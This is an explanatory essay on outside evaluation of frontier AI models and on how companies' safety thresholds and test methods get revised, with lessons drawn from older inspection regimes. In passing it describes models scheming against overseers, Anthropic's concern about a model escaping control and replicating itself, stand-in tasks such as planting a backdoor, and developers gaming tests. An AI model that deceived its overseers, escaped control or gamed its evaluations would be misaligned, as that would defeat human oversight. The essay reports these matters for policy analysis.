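# Third-party evaluation of AI models against safety standards that keep changing

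## What outside evaluators judge, and why their standards have to change

In third-party evaluation of AI, people who do not work for an AI company test its models and examine the company itself. They mostly study the most capable general-purpose models, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and focus on severe harms, such as a model helping someone break into a power grid or make a biological weapon, or working against the people supervising it. Developers also test for these harms themselves. Outsiders are involved because a company that wants to release a model has reasons to find it safe, and because some of the expertise, for instance in virology, is found outside these companies.

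Much outside evaluation refers to the company's own safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Around the end of 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had one. These policies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add protections or stop. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework therefore required stronger safeguards.

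### Testing, verifying, auditing, and judging the standard

If a company states that its model cannot carry out a cyberattack on its own, an outsider can test the model by giving it a series of hacking tasks and counting the successes. But Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, called it very difficult to make sure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

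Verifying a claim is a narrower task, in which the evaluator checks whether one statement is true, such as that the company tested the same version of the model that it later released. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of a training run as another example of something an outsider could verify.

An auditor starts from a stated standard, which may be a law, an industry practice or the company's own framework, and uses records, systems and interviews to check whether the company meets it. Brundage and colleagues argue that a proper audit needs deep access to non-public information, because a company's published account rarely shows the conditions under which it ran a test or whether it left out bad results.

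A company can pass such an audit even if its standard is poor. If models become dangerous well before they reach its hacking threshold, the auditor can still truthfully report full compliance. Judging whether the threshold is in the right place is a separate task that requires knowledge of attackers and defences more than of company records. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates these tasks. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, and this review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Outside reviewers may also comment on the reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports, its periodic assessments of the danger its models pose. Anthropic commits to that deeper review only in certain circumstances, chiefly when a model can automate AI research and the public version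 of the report omits important information.

The same doubt can apply to a single test. An evaluator can repeat a test perfectly and still learn little about the danger if it measures the wrong thing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, asks reviewers to consider whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving, and whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or knowledge of ordinary microbiology.

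### Who does the work

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, gave NPR an estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is best known for measuring the length of tasks a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model deceives its overseers to pursue its own aim. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests models' knowledge and skill in biology, and Transluce researches AI evaluation and oversight.

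The UK and US governments have their own testers. The UK set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute says its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two bodies have found problems before release that developers then fixed. Commercial firms have begun evaluating models more recently. The consulting company Accenture, for example, agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic.

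Outside evaluators do several different jobs. They may repeat a developer's own tests, apply their own methods, or provide expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Even so, developers still do most testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identified who performed 519 evaluations reported in 75 system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models, and found that the companies had done 68% of them internally. The paper also found that developers partly fund some of the outside evaluators.

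### Three layers of a standard

When people say that a safety standard has changed, they may mean that someone has changed the amount of acceptable risk, the criterion that stands for that risk (usually a capability threshold or a required safeguard), or the method for testing whether a model meets that criterion.

Older industries state the accepted risk in numbers. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite both examples and ask how AI companies might use similar limits. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model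 that precisely, so they recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds and use the accepted level of risk to help set those thresholds.

In Koessler and colleagues' procedure, the company first states how much risk it will accept, *r*. It then draws up a risk model, a map of the paths from a model's abilities to actual harm, which gives an estimated risk *R*(*c*) for a model of capability *c* under current safeguards. The capability threshold *c*\* is the highest *c* at which *R*(*c*) is no greater than *r*. Testing gives an estimate of the model's *c*, which the company compares with *c*\*. Koessler and colleagues would let other considerations shift the threshold as well. The threshold depends on *R* as much as on *r*, so it should move if more criminals take up AI or software firms learn to patch faster, even if tolerance for harm stays the same.

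In practice, companies often set capability thresholds without first stating the level of risk they accept, *r*. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI developers mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, and that when they do describe harms, they tend to cover whether harm is possible and neglect much of what determines how likely it is. This gap becomes serious when thresholds are revised, because a company that never wrote down *r* cannot show that a new threshold leaves it unchanged.

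The test method is the easiest part to change today, because a company's own staff can usually do it. Anthropic (2026) reports in its public history of the policy that in 2024 its testers replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy without amending the policy. The company thought the new tasks gave a stronger test, but conceded that one could read the old wording as requiring an amendment. Outside evaluators can change their own methods too, but the company decides how much their results count. OpenAI, for example, describes the independent tests of GPT-5 as a supplement to those it ran under its own framework.

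Changing the criterion requires a more formal process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. In May 2026 Anthropic used this process to revise its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, explaining that the new wording better matched the threat it had in mind. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* likewise presents its protocols as the company's "current understanding", and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

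Companies also mostly decide how much risk to accept, though they seldom express it as a number. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether it justifies a release. The board and the trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger already posed by other companies' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when each developer measures itself against the last, the total danger can gradually rise unnoticed. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the accepted risk, because the public bears it.

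### Fixed and flexible criteria

With a fixed criterion, the company knows beforehand what it has to meet, the evaluator can answer yes or no, and a regulator or customer can hold the company to the answer. Once a company has built a model, it also has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk the model carries is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance prevents this.

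It only partly prevents this, as they acknowledge, because a firm limit gives developers more to gain from a low estimate. Developers can manipulate test scores in the same way. The easiest way to keep a model under a capability threshold is to put little effort into testing it, and an outsider may find it hard to tell low effort from inexperience. When evaluators judge a safeguard, a developer can tune a filter to the attacks in the test and leave it weak against others.

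Fixed criteria also go out of date. A task that marked the threshold of dangerous capability two years ago may now be routine, and attackers may have found a method the drafters never considered. Anthropic writes that it cannot currently specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will then suffice. It asks instead for a strong argument that the model is safe. It admits the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

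The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the whole arrangement rests on trust, since the company can change the policy at any time. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, is less critical. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it will not keep, but it worries that rivals will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both views seem right. Revising a policy openly is better than quietly breaching it, but an evaluator has little to hold the company to if the company can revise the policy again next month.

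Flexible standards can also shorten the time an evaluator's findings stay valid. Models, the software around them and their users' habits all change, and Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to attach validity conditions, the assumptions that must hold for a conclusion to remain valid. A change to the criterion can also invalidate a finding, so readers can't interpret "below the threshold" without knowing which threshold was used and on which date.

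### A worked example with invented numbers

A hypothetical company's framework sets a limit of 50% on a suite of 100 hacking tasks, and a model that reaches the limit needs extra safeguards before release. The limit is based on an accepted risk of 1% a year that the model contributes to a serious attack. The newest model scores 44%, so the company prepares to release it without the extra safeguards. An outside evaluator then gives the same model better tools and several attempts at each task, and it scores 58%. Trying to draw out the most a model can do in this way is called elicitation, and it has raised scores in real evaluations too.

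The first result was weaker than it looked even before the second came in. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the standard error of a 44% score is √(0.44 × 0.56 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 34% to 54%, which includes the limit. The Frontier Model Forum singles out results this close to a threshold as ones outsiders might usefully replicate.

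The company now has several courses open to it.

| What the company revises | Limit | Score that counts | Extra safeguards? | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 44% | No | No realistic attacker could use the better setup |
| Test method | 50% | 58% | Yes | The better setup resembles what an attacker could build |
| Test method and criterion | 64% | 58% | No | 64% on the new setup marks the same ability as 50% on the old |
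| Test method and accepted risk (1% to 2% a year) | 60% | 58% | No | The people exposed to the risk have reason to accept twice as much of it |

If the company revises only the method, the unchanged model needs safeguards that it did not need the day before, because the company now knows more about it. Older models should also be tested again, since one that scored 40% on the old setup may well pass 50% on the new one. The company might object that few attackers have the skills and money that the evaluator's setup took. This is a factual dispute, and testers can make progress on it by building cheaper setups and seeing how the model does.

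Whether raising the limit to 64% is cheating depends partly on why the company's experts originally chose 50%. They may have chosen it because models with that score on the old setup were just becoming useful to unskilled attackers. This model scores 14 points higher on the new setup, and if every model does, 64% marks the same ability as 50% did before and the accepted risk is still 1%. Or the experts may have reasoned that any model able to solve half of these tasks could do serious damage. In that case, a better setup gives no reason to change the limit, and the model is over it. To find out which reasoning the experts used, an evaluator needs the company's record of how it chose 50%. Running a few older models on both setups would also help show whether the 14-point shift is general.

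In the last row, the company does not dispute the measurement. It keeps the limit's original meaning of half the tasks by any available means, accepts the score of 58%, and estimates that the yearly risk at that score is 1.8%. It then decides to accept a yearly risk of 2%, which corresponds to a score of 60% in its own risk model. It may have reasons, such as that the model also helps defenders or that a rival already sells something as capable. An outside evaluator can check the 1.8% estimate, but skill at testing models gives it no authority to decide whether 2% is tolerable. If the company announces only that the limit has moved from 50% to 60%, outsiders cannot tell that it moved because the company decided to accept more risk.

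Timing also matters. If the company had published the 64% limit, and the comparison of older models that supported it, before anyone ran the newest model on the better setup, it could not have picked the limit to fit the result.

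## Before 2023: how older inspection systems revise their standards

Boilers, cars, drugs and company accounts had outside inspectors long before AI models did, and the standards those inspectors used also went out of date. Lawyers and economists have studied when detailed requirements are worth writing, and regulators have tried several ways of revising them.

### Rules and open standards

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and drivers know what it requires before they set out. Lawyers call a duty to drive with reasonable care a standard, because a court decides what it required only after an accident. "Standard" usually has the broader meaning of whatever an inspector judges against, so "open standard" is a clearer name for the legal sense.

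The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule usually costs more to create, since its drafters have to find out in advance what good conduct would be. An open standard costs more to use, because people have to work out what it demands when they decide how to act, and an adjudicator has to work it out again afterwards. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires, which favours rules. Open standards also make it easier for a company to argue after an accident that more care would have been too expensive, since it knows its own costs better than its regulator does.

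Kaplow treats detail as a separate question. A rule can be as detailed as its drafters like, with different speed limits for rain, darkness and heavy lorries, and a court can apply an open standard crudely. Rules are therefore not always cruder than standards, though critics often call them crude because they catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct.

Frequent rewriting changes how the costs of detailed rules and open standards compare. The figures below are invented to illustrate this extension of Kaplow's analysis. Suppose a detailed testing rule costs $2 million to write, and each evaluation under it costs $20,000. An open standard costs $200,000 to write and never needs rewriting, but each evaluation costs $120,000 because the evaluator has to construct and defend a judgement. Evaluators do ten evaluations a year for four years.

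| Regulators write the rule | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the open standard |
|---|---|---|
| Once | $2.8 million | $5.0 million |
| Every two years | $4.8 million | $5.0 million |
| Every year | $8.8 million | $5.0 million |

The rule pays for itself when *N* × *d* is greater than *W*, where *W* is the cost of writing the rule, *d* is the saving on each evaluation and *N* is the number of evaluations between one version and the next. This leaves out the small cost of writing the open standard. With these figures, *N* has to exceed 20, so at ten evaluations a year the rule has to last about two years. At twenty a year, rewriting it annually would roughly break even.

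Few AI companies have safety frameworks, so evaluators would seldom use any rule about them, and knowledge about models changes fast. Both facts favour open standards. But this calculation leaves out harm, which matters most. An out-of-date rule is cheap to apply but may let a dangerous model through. An open standard may do the same if the evaluators are weak or the company picks them.

### Planned adaptation

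A regulator can also keep its detailed rule and plan the revision when it issues the rule. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) reserves the term planned adaptation for programmes that do more than set a review date. The authorities must commit in advance to reconsidering the policy from scratch, and someone must work systematically to have new evidence ready when they do.

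McCray and colleagues searched American regulation, mostly of health, safety and the environment, and found 32 initiatives for reviewing existing rules. Five met the definition. Six of the rejected ones were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept its promise. Other agencies had changed rules without gathering evidence about their effects. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

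The most developed of the five programmes covers six common air pollutants. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the science behind each limit every five years. The agency's research staff summarise the evidence, and a committee of outside scientists checks the summary before policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit. Congress also paid for ten years of research on particulate matter, the fine dust and soot that people breathe in, to inform the coming reviews.

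These reviews led the EPA to change what it measured. Its early limits covered all suspended particles, because officials worried about visible smoke. When studies tied illness more closely to small particles, the agency limited those under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5. In the vocabulary of AI frameworks, this was a change of criterion, and the agency could cite published science to explain it. But the EPA often missed the five-year deadlines, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to. Some of the resulting changes tightened a limit and others relaxed one.

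In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work apart from those who decide whether to change the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Congress cut the board's remaining ties to the regulator in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. AI companies mostly lack this separation between gathering evidence and setting thresholds.

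McCray and colleagues note that outsiders, mainly Congress, imposed planned adaptation on the agencies, none of which had promoted it with enthusiasm. The agencies had respectable reasons. It seems unfair to punish a firm for breaking a rule that may soon disappear, frequent changes make an agency look weak under political pressure, and reviews compete with new rules for a small budget. McCray and colleagues also speculate that firms would rather live with a poor rule than a changing one, and that public-interest groups fear losing if they have to fight the same battle every few years. They argue, however, that a known review date gives scientists and their funders a reason to study whether a rule works, because somebody will want the results. Scientists and funders have little reason to do so when a rule is supposed to be permanent.

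### Regulatory markets

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the German inspection bodies that now check cars, medical devices and much else. Businesses that organise their own inspections may be lenient, but this association could lose money if a boiler it had passed and insured exploded.

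*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes a version in which the government has the final say. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, is now at Anthropic, a company the proposal would regulate. The government sets the outcome that regulation must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators who can show that their methods achieve that outcome, and requires every company in the industry to hire one. Companies may switch regulators, so the regulators compete. Lawmakers have since taken up the idea of licensing private evaluators for AI.

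In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to turn goals into requirements for AI and keep those requirements current, while industry has the skill but was not elected to decide how to weigh innovation against danger. The private regulators could revise their methods as often as they liked without changing the outcomes. They would compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how much safety they deliver, because any regulator that missed the government's outcomes would risk losing its licence.

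Their most detailed example concerns biological weapons. A government would set a date by which every developer of advanced models must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license these companies under the general principle that their testing must justify high confidence that skilled attackers could not use the model to help terrorists produce certain toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" means and reassess the licensed companies frequently at first. They would add specific requirements or metrics as they learned more, so the scheme would start as what Kaplow calls a standard and gain rules over time.

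Hadfield and Clark's proposal for private regulators depends on the government being able to tell whether those regulators have achieved the required outcome. With self-driving cars, officials can count the crashes among each regulator's clients and withdraw its licence if there are too many. No government wants to wait for biological attacks to find out whether a red-teaming company does good work, so its experts would have to judge the quality of the testing itself. They would need much of the technical skill that Hadfield and Clark thought governments lacked, which was why they proposed private regulators.

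Hadfield and Clark discuss other ways regulatory markets could fail. If only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, they cannot support a competitive market of regulators. Private regulators may help their clients cheat in order to keep them. Governments may also neglect to supervise, which can lead to disaster. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were largely shielded from liability for their errors. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, the FAA relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems and had too little money to check the work. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, avoids some of these problems by assuming that the government can make every AI company work with a regulator.

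### Euro NCAP's published timetable

Since 1997 Euro NCAP has crash-tested new cars and given them up to five stars. Seven European governments belong to it, along with motoring and consumer organisations. The rating is voluntary, as the European Transport Safety Council notes in *Euro NCAP* (2026), and supplements the minimum safety standards a car must legally meet to be sold.

Euro NCAP raises its requirements on a timetable that manufacturers know years ahead. A November 2022 roadmap set three dates for new tests, which *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* gives as 2026, 2029 and 2032. Specialists from the member organisations and test laboratories then worked out the details, which the board approved in December 2023, two years before they took effect. According to Euro NCAP's *Rating Review 2023* (2023), the three-year cycle gives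 test designers time to develop procedures and equipment, and manufacturers time to adapt their cars.

Euro NCAP's plan for 2026 to 2028 scores each car out of 100 in four areas: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash. From 2028 a car needs at least 80 in every area for five stars and at least 70 for four. In the first two years, the thresholds for safe driving and crash avoidance are lower. A car's weakest area therefore limits its rating, though a surplus of up to five points can make up for a shortfall in a neighbouring area. A car also cannot get more than four stars, whatever its score, if any part of a crash-test dummy gets a "red" result, the worst grade. Euro NCAP reserved the right to add similar limits because it could not foresee every side effect of a new scoring system. It also warned that the thresholds might need small corrections, since it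 had tested few cars under the previous rules when it set them.

Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Ratings* set a maximum life of six years for a rating, on the grounds that the tests would change so much in that time that an older result would mislead buyers. From 2026 a rating gets a new year stamp automatically if the tests have not changed and the car already meets the next year's thresholds. When a manufacturer asks for a reassessment after a safety update, Euro NCAP applies the requirements in force at that time. Harder tests can lower a car's rating considerably. The Car Expert's *How to understand Euro NCAP car safety ratings* describes the Alfa Romeo Giulietta, which earned five stars in 2010 and three in 2017, although it was the same model.

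Manufacturers often pay for the tests of their own cars and usually choose the laboratory, but Euro NCAP limits what they can gain from this. Its *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) lets Euro NCAP choose how to obtain the test cars, requires them to come at random from normal production, and bars brands from using the same laboratory for more than three tests in a row. If inspectors find what looks like a prototype part, they repeat the test, and for its next two models the manufacturer cannot use one of the more convenient ways of selecting cars.

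The system has still had problems. Motoring journalists rarely correct old articles when a rating expires, according to The Car Expert, so buyers keep reading about five-star ratings that are no longer valid. The tests also encouraged features that worked on the track but irritated drivers, and even a high-scoring lane-keeping system doesn't protect a driver who switches it off. Euro NCAP (2025) acknowledged criticism of annoying warnings and intrusive steering corrections, and from 2026 it also assesses driver aids in ordinary driving.

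Advance notice also makes it hard to tell how demanding a new test is. The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* reports that the first two cars rated under the 2026 rules both got five stars. Two cars are too few to show whether the tests were too easy or the manufacturers used the two years of warning to build safer cars, which is the purpose of the timetable.

### FIPS 140: deadlines, old certificates and queues

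FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information have to use products that meet it. Accredited private laboratories test each module. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Canada's cyber security centre then review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate.

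NIST issued the second version, FIPS 140-2, in 2001 and committed to reviewing it every five years. It published drafts of a successor in 2007 and 2009 but abandoned that text. It did not approve FIPS 140-3 until 2019, and that version adopted an international standard from 2012. Despite its commitment to regular review, NIST had produced one new version in eighteen years, much as McCray and colleagues would have predicted.

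The move from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 followed fixed dates, and old approvals lose value in stages. Reviewers began accepting modules under FIPS 140-3 in September 2020 and began closing FIPS 140-2 to new submissions a year later. Existing FIPS 140-2 certificates could stay active until September 2026, when NIST planned to move them to a "historical" list. Agencies should not buy modules on that list for new systems, but they may keep using them in existing systems if they judge the risk acceptable.

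Deadlines, however, produce queues. Manufacturers hurried to submit products before the old version of the standard closed, while reviewers were still learning the new one. Many then waited more than a year for a government review after the laboratory had finished its work. For example, if reviewers can handle 40 modules a month and a deadline brings in 200 at once, the last one waits five months.

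Slow review is especially harmful for software. A certificate covers one exact version of a module, so it may not cover the new version a manufacturer produces by repairing a security flaw. An agency may then have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. Requiring an AI company to wait for a new evaluation before strengthening a filter would create the same problem.

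### Medical devices that change within approved limits

American makers of medical devices traditionally needed a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement works better for a hip implant than for diagnostic software that its maker could improve every few months with new data. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker may then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

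Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from additional scanners, as long as each new version finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Under the FDA's later guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes and how each will be developed and tested, and assess their risks. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it generally has to go back to the FDA for another review.

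Under a change plan, the manufacturer can revise the product as often as the plan allows, while the criterion agreed with the FDA stays fixed. The original authorisation continues to cover the device as it changes, so it matters which version each update is compared with. If each update may perform up to 1 percentage point worse than the version before it, performance can fall by 10 points over ten updates, but by only 1 point if every update is compared with the original device. Congress saw a related danger in the common American practice of authorising a new device because it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

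The law was too new at the end of 2022 to have a record of failures, but its main weakness was already clear. A plan covers only changes that someone foresaw, and the FDA may not look closely at individual updates. If the fixed set of test scans doesn't represent real patients well, the company can follow the plan faithfully and still make its product worse. Repeated testing on the same scans increases this risk, because developers gradually learn which changes raise the score.

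### Company accounts after Enron

The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Koivula and Tlaie blame the millions in consulting fees that Andersen also earned from Enron, and argue that it ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

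A precise rule also contributed. American accounting practice at the time let a company leave certain partnerships off its balance sheet if, among other conditions, outside investors supplied equity worth at least 3% of the partnership's assets. Enron designed partnerships to meet that threshold. In at least one important case the outside equity fell short, but where it reached 3%, an auditor could approve an arrangement that met the letter of the rule and still misled investors.

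Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the accounting profession wrote its own auditing standards, and audit firms reviewed each other's work. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to take over both tasks. The board writes the standards for audits of listed companies, and each takes effect only if the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's market regulator, approves it. Its inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm cannot threaten to take its business elsewhere. The Act also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

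The board has no fixed cycle for revising its standards. In 2003 it temporarily adopted the profession's existing standards, and many were still in force twenty years later. It can move faster when companies complain. Its 2004 standard for auditing a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in the accounts, led auditors to spend a lot of time on minor risks. In 2007 the board replaced it with a shorter standard focused on serious risks. Companies wanted the change because it saved them money, but that doesn't mean the change was wrong, and the SEC had to approve it in public.

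A new auditing standard normally applies to accounts for periods after a stated date, so earlier audit opinions stand. Inspectors can still find that a past audit did not meet the standard in force at the time. The audit firm may then have to do the missing work and, if the accounts prove wrong, withdraw its opinion.

KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from the board, and some of them obtained confidential lists of the audits its inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff then reviewed and reworked the paperwork for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty for this and for separate cheating on training exams. Inspectors can judge a firm's other audits from a sample only if the firm cannot predict which audits they will choose. AI evaluators face the same problem when their test questions leak to the developer.

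### What does not carry over to AI

Cars and encryption modules change slowly enough for these timetables to work. Euro NCAP's specialists began work on the 2026 rating in 2022, and the cars on sale when they finished still resembled those on sale when they started. An AI company may release several generations of models in four years. Brundage and colleagues expect audit conclusions to be short-lived, whereas a crash-test rating could reasonably last six years. A three-year cycle could still suit the parts of an AI company that change more slowly, such as how it handles staff concerns or who can stop a release.

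Older systems also learn from accidents. Aviation investigators examine every civil air crash, and medical researchers can compare people who breathe more soot with people who breathe less. The severe harms that AI frameworks address have happened rarely or never. Evaluators therefore have to infer from tests what might happen, and they learn less from each scheduled review when few events have occurred since the last one. Near misses may be the best substitute. The transportation board studies them as well as crashes, and AI companies have similar incidents, such as a model getting around a restriction or a filter failing. But the comparison holds only if the companies report these incidents to someone outside.

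General-purpose AI is also less well defined than the products these older systems test. A car carries people along roads, and an encryption module performs a listed set of functions. Hadfield and Clark point out that developers of general-purpose AI cannot anticipate, let alone test, all the ways people will use it. This is the biggest problem for the medical-device approach. The maker of the stroke software can say in advance what retraining should improve, but the developer of a general model often finds out what a new version can do only by testing it after training.

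The size of the industry also matters. The audit board oversees hundreds of firms, and Euro NCAP can compare a car with dozens of rivals that took the same test. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so an evaluator that loses one client may lose much of its income, and changing a threshold may affect a single model. Everyone will know which model that is, and its developer will know more about it than anyone who has to judge the change.

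## 2023 to 2026: AI companies set thresholds, then rewrite them

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in which it credited others with publishing such policies first. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies had to set thresholds for models that did not exist yet, and each has rewritten its framework more than once.

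### One threshold, step by step

Anthropic grouped its requirements into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models in 2023 were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it could substantially help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, or if it showed early signs of being able to survive on its own.

Anthropic worried that a model could escape the company's control, copy itself to rented or stolen servers and find the money to keep running. It called this ability autonomous replication. Staff could not safely test the whole ability, so they chose smaller tasks as stand-ins, such as setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service or planting a backdoor in an open model. Anthropic would treat a model's ability to do half of these tasks as a warning sign.

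Anthropic wanted early warning, so it aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute between the first model to pass the stand-in test and one that could really replicate itself. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic retested whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after three months of other improvements. If a model trained with effective compute *C* narrowly failed, the next test would come by 4*C*, and the dangerous ability should not appear before about 6*C*.

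A model that passed would need the ASL-3 safeguards. These included security strong enough to stop criminal groups from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a check that expert attackers could not get the model to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

OpenAI graded models from low to critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing one only if it scored high or lower. Google DeepMind defined "Critical Capability Levels" and used early-warning tests to catch a model before it reached them. OpenAI planned to retest after every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase,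 but nobody had data that could show which interval was right.

### The Seoul pledges

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set the threshold at which a severe risk became intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below that threshold, it would not develop or release the model. Governments hosted the signing, but the pledges were voluntary and each company chose its own thresholds.

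The Seoul pledge changed little for companies that already had a framework. In a progress report a few days before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) pointed to the framework it had published five months before making the pledge. The pledge had a larger effect on companies that had none. The twelve frameworks on METR's list share several elements, including a commitment to halt development when safeguards lag behind and a procedure for updating the policy. Companies have since used that procedure to weaken the commitment.

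### Anthropic's revisions of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic replaced much of its original safety policy in October 2024 and made two smaller revisions in spring 2025. The change log in the current policy includes a reason for each revision.

| Date | Before | After | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Autonomous replication triggers ASL-3 | It triggers more testing and faster preparation | At the level first chosen, the ability does not call for ASL-3 |
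| October 2024 | Full testing at least every three months | At least every six months | Teams were testing often instead of testing well |
| October 2024 | A sixfold margin, and 1% of compute spent on elicitation | Effort that matches a likely attacker's, and informal estimates of future progress | Fixed methods go out of date, and the science cannot support an exact margin |
| October 2024 | Tests specified in advance | An argument that the model is far enough from the threshold | The best tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand |
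| March 2025 | Define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | Thresholds do not come in neat groups |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider | Theft by insiders adds little to the threats that ASL-3 addresses |

Several of these reasons are good. A team that has to run every test each quarter has little time to improve the tests, and the sixfold margin relied on a forecast that nobody knew how to make. But most of the changes also put judgement in place of something an outsider could have checked. An evaluator could at least ask whether Anthropic had used 1% of compute for elicitation, but has much less to check when the standard is "informal estimates".

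The fourth change in the table made the policy stricter in one respect. Previously, a model stayed at ASL-2 until it passed a specified test. The change required Anthropic to make a case that the model was safely below the threshold, and to apply stronger safeguards if it could not.

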